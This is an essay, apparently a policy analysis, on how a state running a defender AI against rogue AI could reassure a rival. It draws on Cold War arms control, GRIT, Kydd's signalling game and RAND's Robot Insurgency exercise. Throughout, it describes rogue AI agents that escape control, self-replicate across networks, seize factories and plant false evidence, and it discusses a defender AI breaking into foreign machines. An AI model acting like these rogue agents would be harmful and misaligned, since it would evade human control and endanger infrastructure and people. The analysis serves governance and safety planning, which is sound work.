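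The evidence for this pattern is thin. It comes from a handful of cases involving the same two countries, and Gorbachev's steps came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The pattern is still a reasonable starting point for a defender AI, because there are no cases involving one.

A could start by keeping its defender off foreign networks. This resembles the test moratorium because the defender would keep all its abilities and A could reverse the decision in seconds. An aggressive A would give up a valuable chance to plant software in B's power grid ahead of time, but B would have trouble confirming that A had kept its word.

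Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be benign or aggressive, and that an aggressive A would try to break in once a year. If B has a one in five chance of catching each attempt, five years without catching one would raise B's confidence that A is benign only from 50% to about 75%. If an aggressive A would instead wait until it was stronger, B would learn nothing from those five years.

Giving up self-replication looks more promising. A defender that can't copy itself onto new machines can't spread through a foreign country the way Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would. This would hamper an aggressive A, because it would have to attack from machines it already controlled, which B might be able to trace or block. A benign A could still protect its own networks well, because its staff can install the defender wherever they need it. This comes close to the one situation in which Montgomery thinks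 a state can reveal its motives safely. A benign A would mainly be worse at hunting rogue AI that had spread abroad.

An AI that can operate a computer well enough to defend it can probably also copy files, so engineers can't remove self-replication as a separate part and show an inspector that it is gone. A could train the defender not to copy itself, but A's engineers could later reverse that training.

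A stronger version would make the defender so large that it could run only on specialised chips in a data centre, and not on an ordinary power station's computers. B's experts could check this on a visit, but B would still have to worry that A had secretly trained a smaller version, or that the defender could attack B from the data centre.

The last option is to cap the number of copies. This is the closest to the INF Treaty, because running an AI takes hardware, which inspectors can count. If each copy needs eight chips, a data centre with 4,000 chips can run at most 500 copies at once. A cap would limit how many targets an aggressive A could attack at the same time, while leaving a benign A with a working defender. The inspectors would need to count A's other data centres too. If A had another million chips doing commercial work, it could switch them over and start 125,000 more copies,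 probably within hours. A cap is therefore much easier to reverse than the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty.

A cap on the number of copies also doesn't limit how capable each copy is. A could stay at 500 copies while making each one faster and better at breaking into systems, much as Khrushchev cut soldiers while building missiles. Five hundred copies might be enough to shut down a country's power grid, even if they are too few to disable the whole country. B would want the cap to cover the total computing power the defender uses, but even that wouldn't limit improvements in the software.

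A could combine the last two options by running a very large defender on a fixed set of chips, in buildings that B's inspectors can visit. It would also have to restrain its intelligence agencies, which might be tempted to hint at a second, secret defender to scare off attackers. The American deception over biological weapons suggests that B would believe such hints.

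## Can trust be built in steps before the AI becomes too powerful?

Gorbachev made one large concession after another and waited years for Washington to trust him. State A could instead make a small concession, invite State B to match it, and take a bigger risk only after B has responded. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of this kind in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse, hoping that friendly steps could prompt more friendly steps, as threats provoke more threats in an ordinary arms race.

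Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine in Portland, Oregon, quotes six rules from the book. The side that starts should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form. It should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. The steps should be unpredictable to the opponent and span varied fields, such as science, trade and weapons. They must be sincere, because Osgood expected both allies and enemies to see through a trick. The steps should continue for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond at once.

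This persistence distinguishes GRIT from tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other player's last move. If B misread A's first offer as a trick, A would keep making offers and B could still respond to the third. But B might accept every concession and give nothing back. By 1980 Osgood had expanded his rules to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first, according to Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear non-proliferation researcher.

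### Kennedy's speech, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later, and that within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. Negotiators initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere on 25 July, 45 days after the speech. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the next day Khrushchev told an American diplomat that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

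Kennedy probably wasn't following Osgood, even though this looks like GRIT working just as Osgood described. Bidgood found the book listed among Kennedy's papers, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The speech also wasn't the only reason for the treaty, because Kennedy used it to announce that talks in Moscow would begin shortly.

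Neither government gave up much. Both could go on testing underground, and Kennedy could have withdrawn his pledge at any time. An aggressive Soviet leader could have done everything that Khrushchev did, so the exchange probably improved the mood more than it revealed anyone's intentions.

The exchange stalled by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it in *The Kennedy Experiment*, thought it had worked too well. The Soviet Union began to propose steps of its own, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected, officials worried that the Western public was hoping for too much, and an election was approaching. Some Americans had disliked the speech from the start, and the *Columbus Dispatch* called it an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. State A could run into similar trouble if it offered to share reports of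 AI incidents and B replied by proposing inspections of the defender's data centres. A's government would then have to accept more than it had planned or look insincere.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Bush and Gorbachev gave up far more, and faster, in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, mostly short-range weapons for battlefield use. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two thirds. Gorbachev largely matched these steps eight days later. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, estimate that the two sides withdrew at least 25,000 tactical weapons and have since dismantled most of them, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential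 Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the whole American nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994.

Both governments moved quickly partly because they feared that Soviet tactical nuclear weapons would escape everyone's control. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and the weapons were scattered across republics that Moscow might soon not control. Sokov and Potter describe a foiled attempt by an opposition movement in Azerbaijan to seize some of them. This danger may be the closest nuclear parallel to rogue AI, and it gave each government its own reasons to act, whatever it thought of the other. A serious rogue AI incident might do the same for A and B.

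The drawback of moving so quickly was that neither side gave exact numbers or let the other check what it had done. They even disagreed about what they had promised. Bush had said that some warheads would go into "central storage", which the Americans took to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use them. The Russians took it to mean any depot run by a particular department of the defence ministry, and some of those depots were on naval bases. A and B could easily have the same kind of disagreement about what counts as a foreign network.

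The pledges also took years to carry out. According to the Center for History and New Media, the CIA calculated in November 1991 that Gorbachev's promises covered almost three quarters of Soviet tactical warheads, but it doubted that he could carry them out. The United States planned to finish its cuts by 1998 but finished in 2003. In 2004 Russia called its pledges a goodwill gesture and said they no longer bound it, although Sokov and Potter think it completed the cuts two or three years later. Gorbachev had asked for a binding treaty with verification, but the United States wasn't ready to negotiate one, and then the Soviet Union collapsed.

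The withdrawals are weak evidence that matching steps create trust, because the two governments already trusted each other a good deal. They had been cooperating for several years, and National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush's measures took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Many of the weapons had also lost their purpose with the end of the Cold War. The withdrawals do show that rivals who already trust each other can act within days when they share a danger.

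### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested GRIT under simpler conditions. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent was secretly a program. When it used GRIT, it stated its general intentions, announced its choices in advance and retaliated to some extent if the participant exploited it. Participants cooperated more with GRIT than when the program made deceitful announcements, played tit-for-tat in silence or cooperated half the time. GRIT's advantage disappeared near the end, when all four versions of the program cooperated every time. Groups responded to GRIT as well as individuals did, which is mildly encouraging, since governments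 are groups.

GRIT also worked on competitive people. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 participants as cooperators or competitors. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Constant cooperation may have failed because it gave competitors nothing to fear.

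The tit-for-tat player in the 1978 study never communicated, so the announcements alone might explain GRIT's success. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) varied strategy and communication separately in a game presented to 80 people as an arms race. GRIT still drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and it worked best with communication. But participants took advantage of GRIT more often.

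When the program was exploited in these experiments, it lost a few points and could recover in the next round. State B might have no chance to recover if State A used early cooperation to gain a decisive advantage. Bidgood cites a similar warning from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler: nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who behaved well on small issues will still do so when it could gain more by cheating.

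### How big should the first step be?

Kydd addresses Wheeler's problem by asking how large a first step must be before an aggressive state would refuse to take it. The model has two players and two rounds. Each player knows whether it is benign or aggressive but not which the other is, so each doubts the other. In each round they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they see the results of the first round before playing the second.

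Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model using these second-round payoffs, in dollars:

| What a player and its opponent do | If the player is benign | If the player is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| The player defects, the opponent cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The player cooperates, the opponent defects | 0 | 0 |

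A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, while an aggressive one would rather exploit a cooperative opponent. All first-round payoffs are multiplied by a number, α, so if α is 0.5, the first round is worth half as much as the second.

Trust, written *t*, is again the probability that the other player is benign. If the second round were the only one, a benign player would cooperate only if *t* was at least one half. When *t* is lower, the players need to learn about each other from the first round. They can if benign players cooperate in that round and aggressive ones don't, because two players who have both cooperated then know that they can safely do so again.

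An aggressive player gains α/3 by defecting rather than cooperating in the first round, whatever the opponent does. By cooperating, it could fool a benign opponent and exploit that opponent in the second round for an extra 2/3. Since the opponent is benign with probability *t*, the deception is worth 2*t*/3 on average. An aggressive player therefore reveals itself by defecting in the first round if α is at least 2*t*.

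A benign player who cooperates with another benign player gains α/3 in the first round and 2/3 in the second, compared with defecting. If the opponent turns out to be aggressive, it loses α/3. The risk is worth taking if α is no more than 2*t*/(1−2*t*). The first step separates the types only if it falls between these two limits:

| Trust (t) | Smallest first step that works (α) | Largest first step that works (α) |
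|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

As long as trust isn't zero, some first step will work. Kydd concludes that two states that want only security can always find a way to reassure each other. But when trust is low, they have to choose the step almost perfectly. The ranges of first steps that work at trust levels of 0.1 and 0.2 don't overlap, so a state that mistook one level for the other would choose a step that failed. Governments can't measure trust or stakes nearly that precisely.

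In another possible outcome of the game, both players always defect because each expects the other to. Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to cooperate, but it is harder to dismiss when the players are governments used to competing.

### An aggressive state has to give something up now

In the power-shift game, an aggressive A gives up nothing by behaving well until it has its decisive advantage. In Kydd's game, an aggressive player can exploit its opponent immediately. If it cooperates instead, it gives up a gain that a benign player doesn't want, so early cooperation is evidence that a player is benign.

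It also means A's restraint today proves little if the defender can't do much harm today. Suppose the most A could gain by turning the defender on B now is a hundredth of what it could gain after AI has given it a decisive advantage. Then α is at most 0.01, which can expose an aggressive A only if trust is 0.5% or lower. At a more ordinary level of trust, an aggressive A has good reason to cooperate for now and wait.

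At least one step has to be large compared with everything that comes after it. If all the steps are small, an aggressive A could take every one, however many there are, enjoy the ordinary benefits of cooperation, and still wait for a much larger gain later.

### Do people behave as the model predicts?

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University. They set trust at one third, one half or two thirds, told the players which it was, and varied α from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, each player guessed whether the opponent was benign and said how confident they were. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

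As Kydd predicted, riskier cooperation was a stronger signal that a player was benign. When α was 0.2, benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation, so cooperation was weak evidence that an opponent was benign. When α was 2, they accounted for nearly 85% of it. Players' trust also rose more after riskier cooperation. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

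But far fewer pairs succeeded than the model predicts. In the model, benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their success rate peaked at just over 40%. Even when trust was two thirds, the rate peaked at 54%. When trust was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

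Many benign players were too cautious, defecting 43% of the time when they should have cooperated in the first round. If two benign players each have a 57% chance of cooperating, both will do so only about a third of the time. Defecting also reduced their expected earnings. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, for example, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by defecting. The overcautious players guessed their opponent's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Playing more games didn't make people behave differently.

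Real rivals might do worse than the students. The lowest trust level Yoder and Haynes tested was one third, and B might trust A much less than that. The students also knew the true stakes and odds, while A and B would have to estimate both. But Yoder and Haynes think experienced officials might reason better than students. Officials also have more to lose than a dollar, which could make them either more careful or more fearful.

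### Should states simply assume the worst?

Offensive realists would agree with the cautious students. This school of international relations, whose members include John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, holds that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions and have to prepare for the worst. Yoder and Haynes describe its objection to reassurance as a "Goldilocks problem": offensive realists think that a friendly step is rarely, if ever, both risky enough to discourage an aggressive state from taking it and safe enough for a benign state to take.

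Kydd's model shows that such a step exists for rational players at any level of trust, so the strictest version of the objection fails. The experiment gives some support to a weaker version, since low trust made cooperation harder and many benign players acted as if they assumed the worst. But many others in the same position took the risk, and most of them judged their opponents correctly. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking comes from decision-makers rather than their situation. If so, State A's chances depend partly on who governs B.

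Another argument for pessimism concerns weapons more than intentions. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) considers two peaceful countries that each have a slightly inaccurate estimate of whether attack or defence has the advantage. Each would attack if attack had the advantage. If defence had the advantage, each would cooperate as long as it thought the other was more likely than not to cooperate too.

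Suppose two countries each plan to cooperate whenever their own estimate favours defence by more than some threshold. A country whose estimate is exactly at the threshold would think there was an even chance that the other's estimate was lower and that the other would defect. That risk is too high, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to any threshold, so in this game they never cooperate, even if both are certain that defence has the advantage, because neither is certain what estimate the other expects it to have.

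Real leaders don't follow chains of reasoning this long, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for deep suspicion. Yoder and Haynes reply that the countries in this model can only talk, so it doesn't rule out reassurance through steps that require sacrifice. The model still fits defender AI uncomfortably well, since nobody is sure whether AI favours attack or defence in cyberspace. A and B would learn more by watching a test together than by exchanging reports, because each would know what the other had seen.

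### A ladder for a defender AI

Suppose A announces that it wants to take three steps with B, each riskier than the last, and invites B to match them.

| Step | What A does | What B could do in return | What an aggressive A would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident notices | Tells B promptly when an AI system escapes control | Sends notices of its own | Very little |
| Hold observed tests | Lets B's experts watch the defender hunt a rogue AI on a sealed network | Lets A's experts watch its own tests | Methods that B could learn to block |
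| Give notice before action abroad | Asks B before the defender enters a machine there | Keeps officials on call to answer quickly | The chance to surprise B |

Both types of A would probably send the incident notices. Like the hotline of 1963, the notices would be useful mainly for getting the two governments talking. B could also check them against its own intelligence. If A left out an incident that B already knew about, B would learn something about A before risking much.

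B would learn more from the observed tests. For example, engineers could build an isolated copy of part of a power company's network, release a captured or specially built rogue AI in it, and let the defender find the rogue. B's experts would see how the defender breaks into machines and could then close the same openings in B's own systems. If A planned to use those openings against B, it would not want to reveal them and would probably show B a weaker version of the defender. The test would therefore work best if B's experts chose the network and the hiding places. B would have reason to be suspicious if the defender kept failing at tasks A claimed it could do.

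If A promised to give notice before acting abroad, B could treat any unannounced visit as hostile, and A could no longer excuse one by saying it was chasing a rogue AI. But an aggressive A could give notice for years and break the agreement only when it attacked.

A would have to decide what to do if B didn't respond. Osgood advises carrying on for a while, and A gives up little by doing so while it is only sharing incident notices. Betz's results suggest that A should be less patient once it is holding observed tests, because B could study the defender's methods and offer nothing back. A could say at the start how many tests it would hold before it expected B to host one.

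### Is there enough time?

Governments can exchange promises quickly, as they did in 1963 and 1991, but trust has usually grown more slowly. Gorbachev took more than four years to persuade American leaders. Leading AI developers in 2026 release stronger models every few months. B's experts might learn little from a test they watched in the spring about the defender A was using by the autumn, so A would have to keep repeating the test.

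Fast progress also makes it easier for an aggressive A to wait. Suppose that what A could gain by exploiting B doubles every six months until A reaches a decisive advantage, and that trust is one third. In Kydd's game, a first step is then informative only if it puts at least two thirds of the final prize at stake. Six months before A reaches its decisive advantage, it could gain only half that prize by exploiting B, so no step would be large enough. An informative step becomes possible only in the last three and a half months. If the doubling took three years, A and B would have 21 months in which to take such a step.

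With trust at 0.1, a step worth a fifth of the final prize would be enough, and A could take it about 14 months before the end. But the step would have to be almost exactly the right size, and B would need to know roughly when the end was coming, which it probably wouldn't if AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as Miles Brundage warns.

State A can limit what its own defender is allowed to do, even though it can't control how quickly AI improves everywhere. It could start sharing incident notices immediately, since that needs no treaty. It could keep the defender on its own networks until B's experts had watched the tests, and repeat the tests before giving a stronger version any authority abroad. The defender's reach would then grow no faster than the two governments could check it. A would find these limits hardest to keep during a real outbreak of rogue AI,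 when waiting for B's experts might let the outbreak spread.

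## What does reassuring a rival cost the defence against rogue AI?

When two rivals limit their missiles, each gives up some power over the other. But a defender AI is meant for use against a third party, rogue AI, so a limit that reassures State B may also help a rogue AI, for example by giving it somewhere to hide. Similar problems arise when several states build missile defences. *Nuclear Dynamics In A Multipolar Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense World* (Federation of American Scientists, 2017) uses the term "security trilemma" for nested security dilemmas, in which a step one state takes against a second also alarms a third.

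Missile defence is the closest precedent for a defender AI. For more than 30 years the United States tried, without fully succeeding, to convince Moscow that its systems were no threat. It first offered to share one, and later said they were meant to stop missiles from smaller states.

### Reagan offers to share his shield

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. According to the Nuclear Museum, he suggested days later that a president could give the Soviet Union the same shield, to prove that neither side needed its missiles any more.

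Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share missile defences with the Soviets. In June 1986 he told his advisers privately that the Soviets opposed SDI because they "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage". According to a State Department note, he wanted to propose that each side invite the other to watch its tests, deploy defences only as both cut their missiles, and share any system that the tests showed to work.

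His officials worried that sharing the shield would ruin it. Jay Keyworth, Reagan's former science adviser, had proposed that the two countries jointly control defences in space. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* summarised a study of this idea, which found that joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly stop the shield from working, or teach it how to build countermeasures. Any better plan would have to show credibly that the United States wasn't seeking superiority, without weakening the defence, exposing intelligence sources or costing more than the shield was worth. A would have to meet much the same requirements if it offered B a share in its defender.

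At the Reykjavik summit on 11 October 1986, Reagan offered Mikhail Gorbachev a treaty to share the benefits of the shield as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He said the shield would protect everyone from a madman, and named Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Gorbachev could not take the offer seriously. The United States wouldn't even give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment or milk factories, he said, and sharing its high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others wouldn't get the benefits, but Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

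Gorbachev had good reason to be sceptical. In early 1987, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Secretary of State George Shultz reminded his colleagues that they were offering the benefits of SDI, "not the technology". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the idea of sharing "has always scared the pants off some". Reagan now wanted an international group to monitor the project, but when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement, Reagan answered "Hell no!" Even if Reagan was sincere, the offer depended on later officials handing over technology that his own officials already wanted to keep.

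Sharing only the benefits would have been expensive too. Shultz thought the clearest way to do it was to eliminate ballistic missiles, and Reagan asked the military what that would involve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the United States could make the change by 1996 without increasing risk or without increasing cost, "but not both", according to newly published records quoted in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025).

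### America leaves the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks.

In diplomatic notes reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the Bush government argued that states and groups other than Russia were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some of these states were developing long-range missiles, and that the United States had to defend itself against them. Bush didn't accuse Russia of anything, and he said that withdrawing from the treaty would not undermine Russian security.

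Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but agreed that it did not threaten Russia. He reasoned that Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. Russia's own missiles let him stay calm whether or not he believed Bush's assurances. State B could be equally calm about a defender AI if its networks were strong enough to keep the defender out, but few governments could be sure of that.

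The threat from smaller states grew more slowly than Americans had feared. *Increasing Nuclear Threats through Strategic Missile Defense* (2020), a working paper from the University of Maryland, argues that alarmist projections were critical in winning support for the withdrawal. Eighteen years later, North Korea was the only "rogue state" that could pose a near-term nuclear threat to the American homeland. A rival might conclude from this that the smaller states had been a pretext. B could likewise suspect that A's warnings about rogue AI were a pretext, especially if A based them on secret evidence.

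A few months before the withdrawal, Glaser and Fetter (2001) pointed out in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* that a defence concerned only with rogue states would be a "normal" security issue. Governments would mainly have to ask whether it worked and how dangerous the threat was. A defender AI would also be a normal issue if it could work only against rogue AI.

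### The dispute over sites in Europe

The Bush administration then planned to put ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to guard against Iran. Russia objected strongly, and in October 2007 the United States looked for a compromise. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said it might build the sites but not activate them until it had "definitive proof" of an Iranian threat, such as missile tests, according to CBS News' *U.S. Could Wait For "Proof" Of Iran Threat*.

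Russia may have heard a more generous offer. A few days earlier, Sevastopulo (2007) reported in the Financial Times that the United States would wait until both sides agreed there was a threat, which would have given Russia something close to a veto. American leaders also disagreed in public about how urgent the shield was. *Missile Defense* (Spring, Brookes and McNamara 2007) points out that Bush called the need for it "urgent" within hours of Gates's remarks.

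When the written proposals arrived, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov complained of "a serious rollback". According to the Arms Control Association, he accused Washington of dropping three ideas it had discussed earlier: leaving the silos empty until a threat appeared, allowing a permanent Russian presence at the sites, and giving Russia a say in activating them. Each would have reassured Russia but made it harder for the United States to use the shield quickly.

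President Obama cancelled the plan on 17 September 2009, but BASIC (2018), a security think tank, stresses that he had not given up on missile defence in Europe. He announced a replacement the same day, under which the United States would deploy a different kind of interceptor on ships and on land, in phases that it could adapt to the Iranian threat. Russia cautiously welcomed the change, but objected as it learned more. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* says that the fourth phase worried Russian leaders most, because its faster interceptors might be able to stop Russia's long-range missiles.

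Russia asked for legally binding limits on US missile defences. Ellen Tauscher, who handled the issue at the State Department, was willing to "put it in writing" that the defences weren't directed at Russia, but not to accept limits on them. She explained that missile defences "must necessarily keep pace with the evolution of the threat" (Joyner, 2011, *US 'Prepared to Put it in Writing'*). In RTTNews' *US Rejects Russia's Demand For Legal Guarantee On Missile Defense Capability*, she said the Russians wanted "a piece of paper they can point to" when an American ship entered certain waters or an interceptor reached a certain speed. She refused partly because the ships also had other jobs.

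In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fourth phase. As Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev had warned that deploying it would start a new arms race, according to the European Leadership Network's *Obama's missile defence flexibility*. The cancellation didn't satisfy Russia, which had wanted a binding limit on the whole system. The United States had removed the part that alarmed Russia most, but it could build something similar later.

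The United States wanted to be free to improve the shield in case Iran's missiles improved, and Russia feared that an improved shield would work against Russian missiles. A and B would have the same disagreement about a defender, but a rogue AI could change its methods in days, while a new missile takes years to develop. The United States also had time for a long argument because Iran wasn't firing missiles at it in the meantime.

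### How much can A disclose?

B can't trust A's defender without seeing it, but whatever A reveals might help someone defeat it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, discuss this problem for superintelligence. They argue that a race to build it would be a *trust dilemma*, also called a Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table can also be read with the last two numbers swapped, but that would contradict their argument.) With these payoffs, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

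The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states sign so few arms control treaties because it is hard to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating without also showing them how to attack the country they are inspecting. Related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that this is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

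Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have both features. It would need enormous data centres, and a state could keep these apart from the computers that run its military AI. Katzke and Futerman are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in general.

A defender AI is closer to their hard case. It has to work inside the networks it protects, so inspectors who monitored it would see those networks too. They would also have to judge what a working system might do, which is harder than checking that nobody is building a forbidden one. A also has to worry that a rogue AI may have broken into B's government computers, where it could read whatever A tells B.

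A could still share some facts fairly safely, such as how much computing power the defender uses, what rules it follows and, after a delay, which foreign machines it has entered. A would want to hide the signs the defender uses to recognise a rogue AI and the software flaws it uses to enter machines, because a rogue AI could use knowledge of either to escape. But B wants to know about those flaws more than almost anything else, because A could also use them in an attack.

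### How long can A wait, and where can it go?

A rogue AI that copies itself could spread during consultation. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours and A has promised to consult B for 24 hours before acting on B's machines. The number would double four times before A could act, so A would face 16 times as many copies as at the start.

| Length of consultation | Copies at the end, starting from 1,000 |
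|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 1,120 |
| 6 hours | 2,000 |
| 24 hours | 16,000 |
| 48 hours | 256,000 |

A real outbreak would slow as the AI ran out of machines it could break into, and A could fight it at home while waiting. But the table suggests that officials should agree on as much as possible beforehand. They might confirm an alarm within an hour if they had already settled what A could do next, but they could hardly negotiate A's response in that time.

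Narrow authority also weakens the defence. Suppose A's defender may not enter B's networks, which hold a tenth of the rogue AI's copies, but deletes every copy elsewhere. At the same rate of growth, the remaining copies would be back to the original total in about 20 hours. A rogue AI that knew about the rule might move to B's machines to avoid deletion.

If B cleaned its own networks, A could respect the limit without leaving the rogue AI a place to hide. A could help by telling B how to recognise its copies, much as Shultz planned to share the benefits of SDI but not the technology. Lending B the defender would help more, but B's engineers could then look for ways to defeat it. If A refused to sell B even ordinary advanced chips, B might also doubt the offer, for the same reason Gorbachev doubted Reagan's.

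### A crisis in which nobody knows who attacked

These choices get harder if A doesn't know that it is facing a rogue AI. RAND explored this problem in Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack exercise that it ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former American officials and most of the rest were analysts. Each group played the president's advisers for two hours.

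In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and the participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents, whose goals nobody knew, had carried out the attack and were still spreading and taking over factories.

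Participants did not know who the culprit was, and they found that the best response to each suspect ruled out the best responses to the others. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly ask China for close cooperation while mobilising against it.

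Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in all four runs said that working with other countries, including China, was vital. They wished that the two governments had already set up a private channel for such a crisis. They also wanted ways to strike back at the AI, and their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. But they still worried that China and other states would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter them.

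The exercise can't show what China would have done, because nobody played China. The participants also had no earlier promises to keep. If they had promised to consult China before acting on Chinese machines, that promise would have been very hard to keep in the first half of the exercise, because consulting China might have meant warning the attacker.

A small doubt might be enough to make State A break such a promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A gains 10 from consulting B if a rogue AI is responsible, because B will help, but loses 30 if B is responsible, because B will use the warning. A then does better by keeping quiet if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to be behind the attack. A might have made the promise sincerely, while imagining an outbreak in which everyone knew what was happening.

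B would then see A break its word and send a powerful AI into B's networks during a crisis. If B knew it was innocent, it might conclude that A had invented the rogue AI as an excuse. A rogue AI could encourage this by planting false evidence against B. In one run of RAND's exercise, participants noted that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so A and B might not be able to talk.

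Participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected. A's commitments to B should restrict only what A does abroad, so that A can take these steps at home immediately. The two governments could also agree in advance how to examine a captured copy together, and keep a way of communicating that doesn't depend on the internet.

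### Escape clauses

A commitment without exceptions may not hold in an emergency. If a rogue AI were shutting down A's hospitals from servers in B, A's leaders would probably send in the defender despite the commitment, and B could predict this. But a broad exception wouldn't reassure B either. If A could enter B's networks whenever A's "supreme interests" required it, an aggressive A would claim that they did.

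The ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause was broad in this way because each government decided for itself what counted as an extraordinary event. Its main protection was the six-month delay. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) includes an American draft in which both sides would pledge not to withdraw for ten years. They failed to agree, partly because Gorbachev also wanted to confine work on space defences to laboratories.

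A state may give up very little by making a pledge like this. Shultz told Reagan in June 1986 that they could accept a promise to stay in the treaty for five or six years, because they wouldn't be ready to decide on deployment before then. Reagan later offered seven years without deployment, and Weinberger told the 1987 meeting that the offer had "entailed no real cost to the SDI program". State A could likewise promise to keep its defender out of foreign networks for three years if it expected to need that long to make the defender work there. B should ask when A would first want to use the exception, and whether the pledge lasts beyond that date.

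Notice periods, narrow triggers and prior consent would each handle an emergency differently:

| Clause | What A could do | What B would gain | What it would cost in an outbreak | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Drop its limits six months after telling B | Time to prepare | Six months is far too long | B sabotages the defender before the notice runs out |
| Narrow trigger | Enter certain machines once an agreed test confirms a rogue AI there | A limit on when and where A can act | The time the test takes | A stages an outbreak, or the rogue AI avoids setting off the test |
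| Prior consent | Enter only when B says yes | A veto | As long as B takes to answer | B refuses, stalls or can't be reached |

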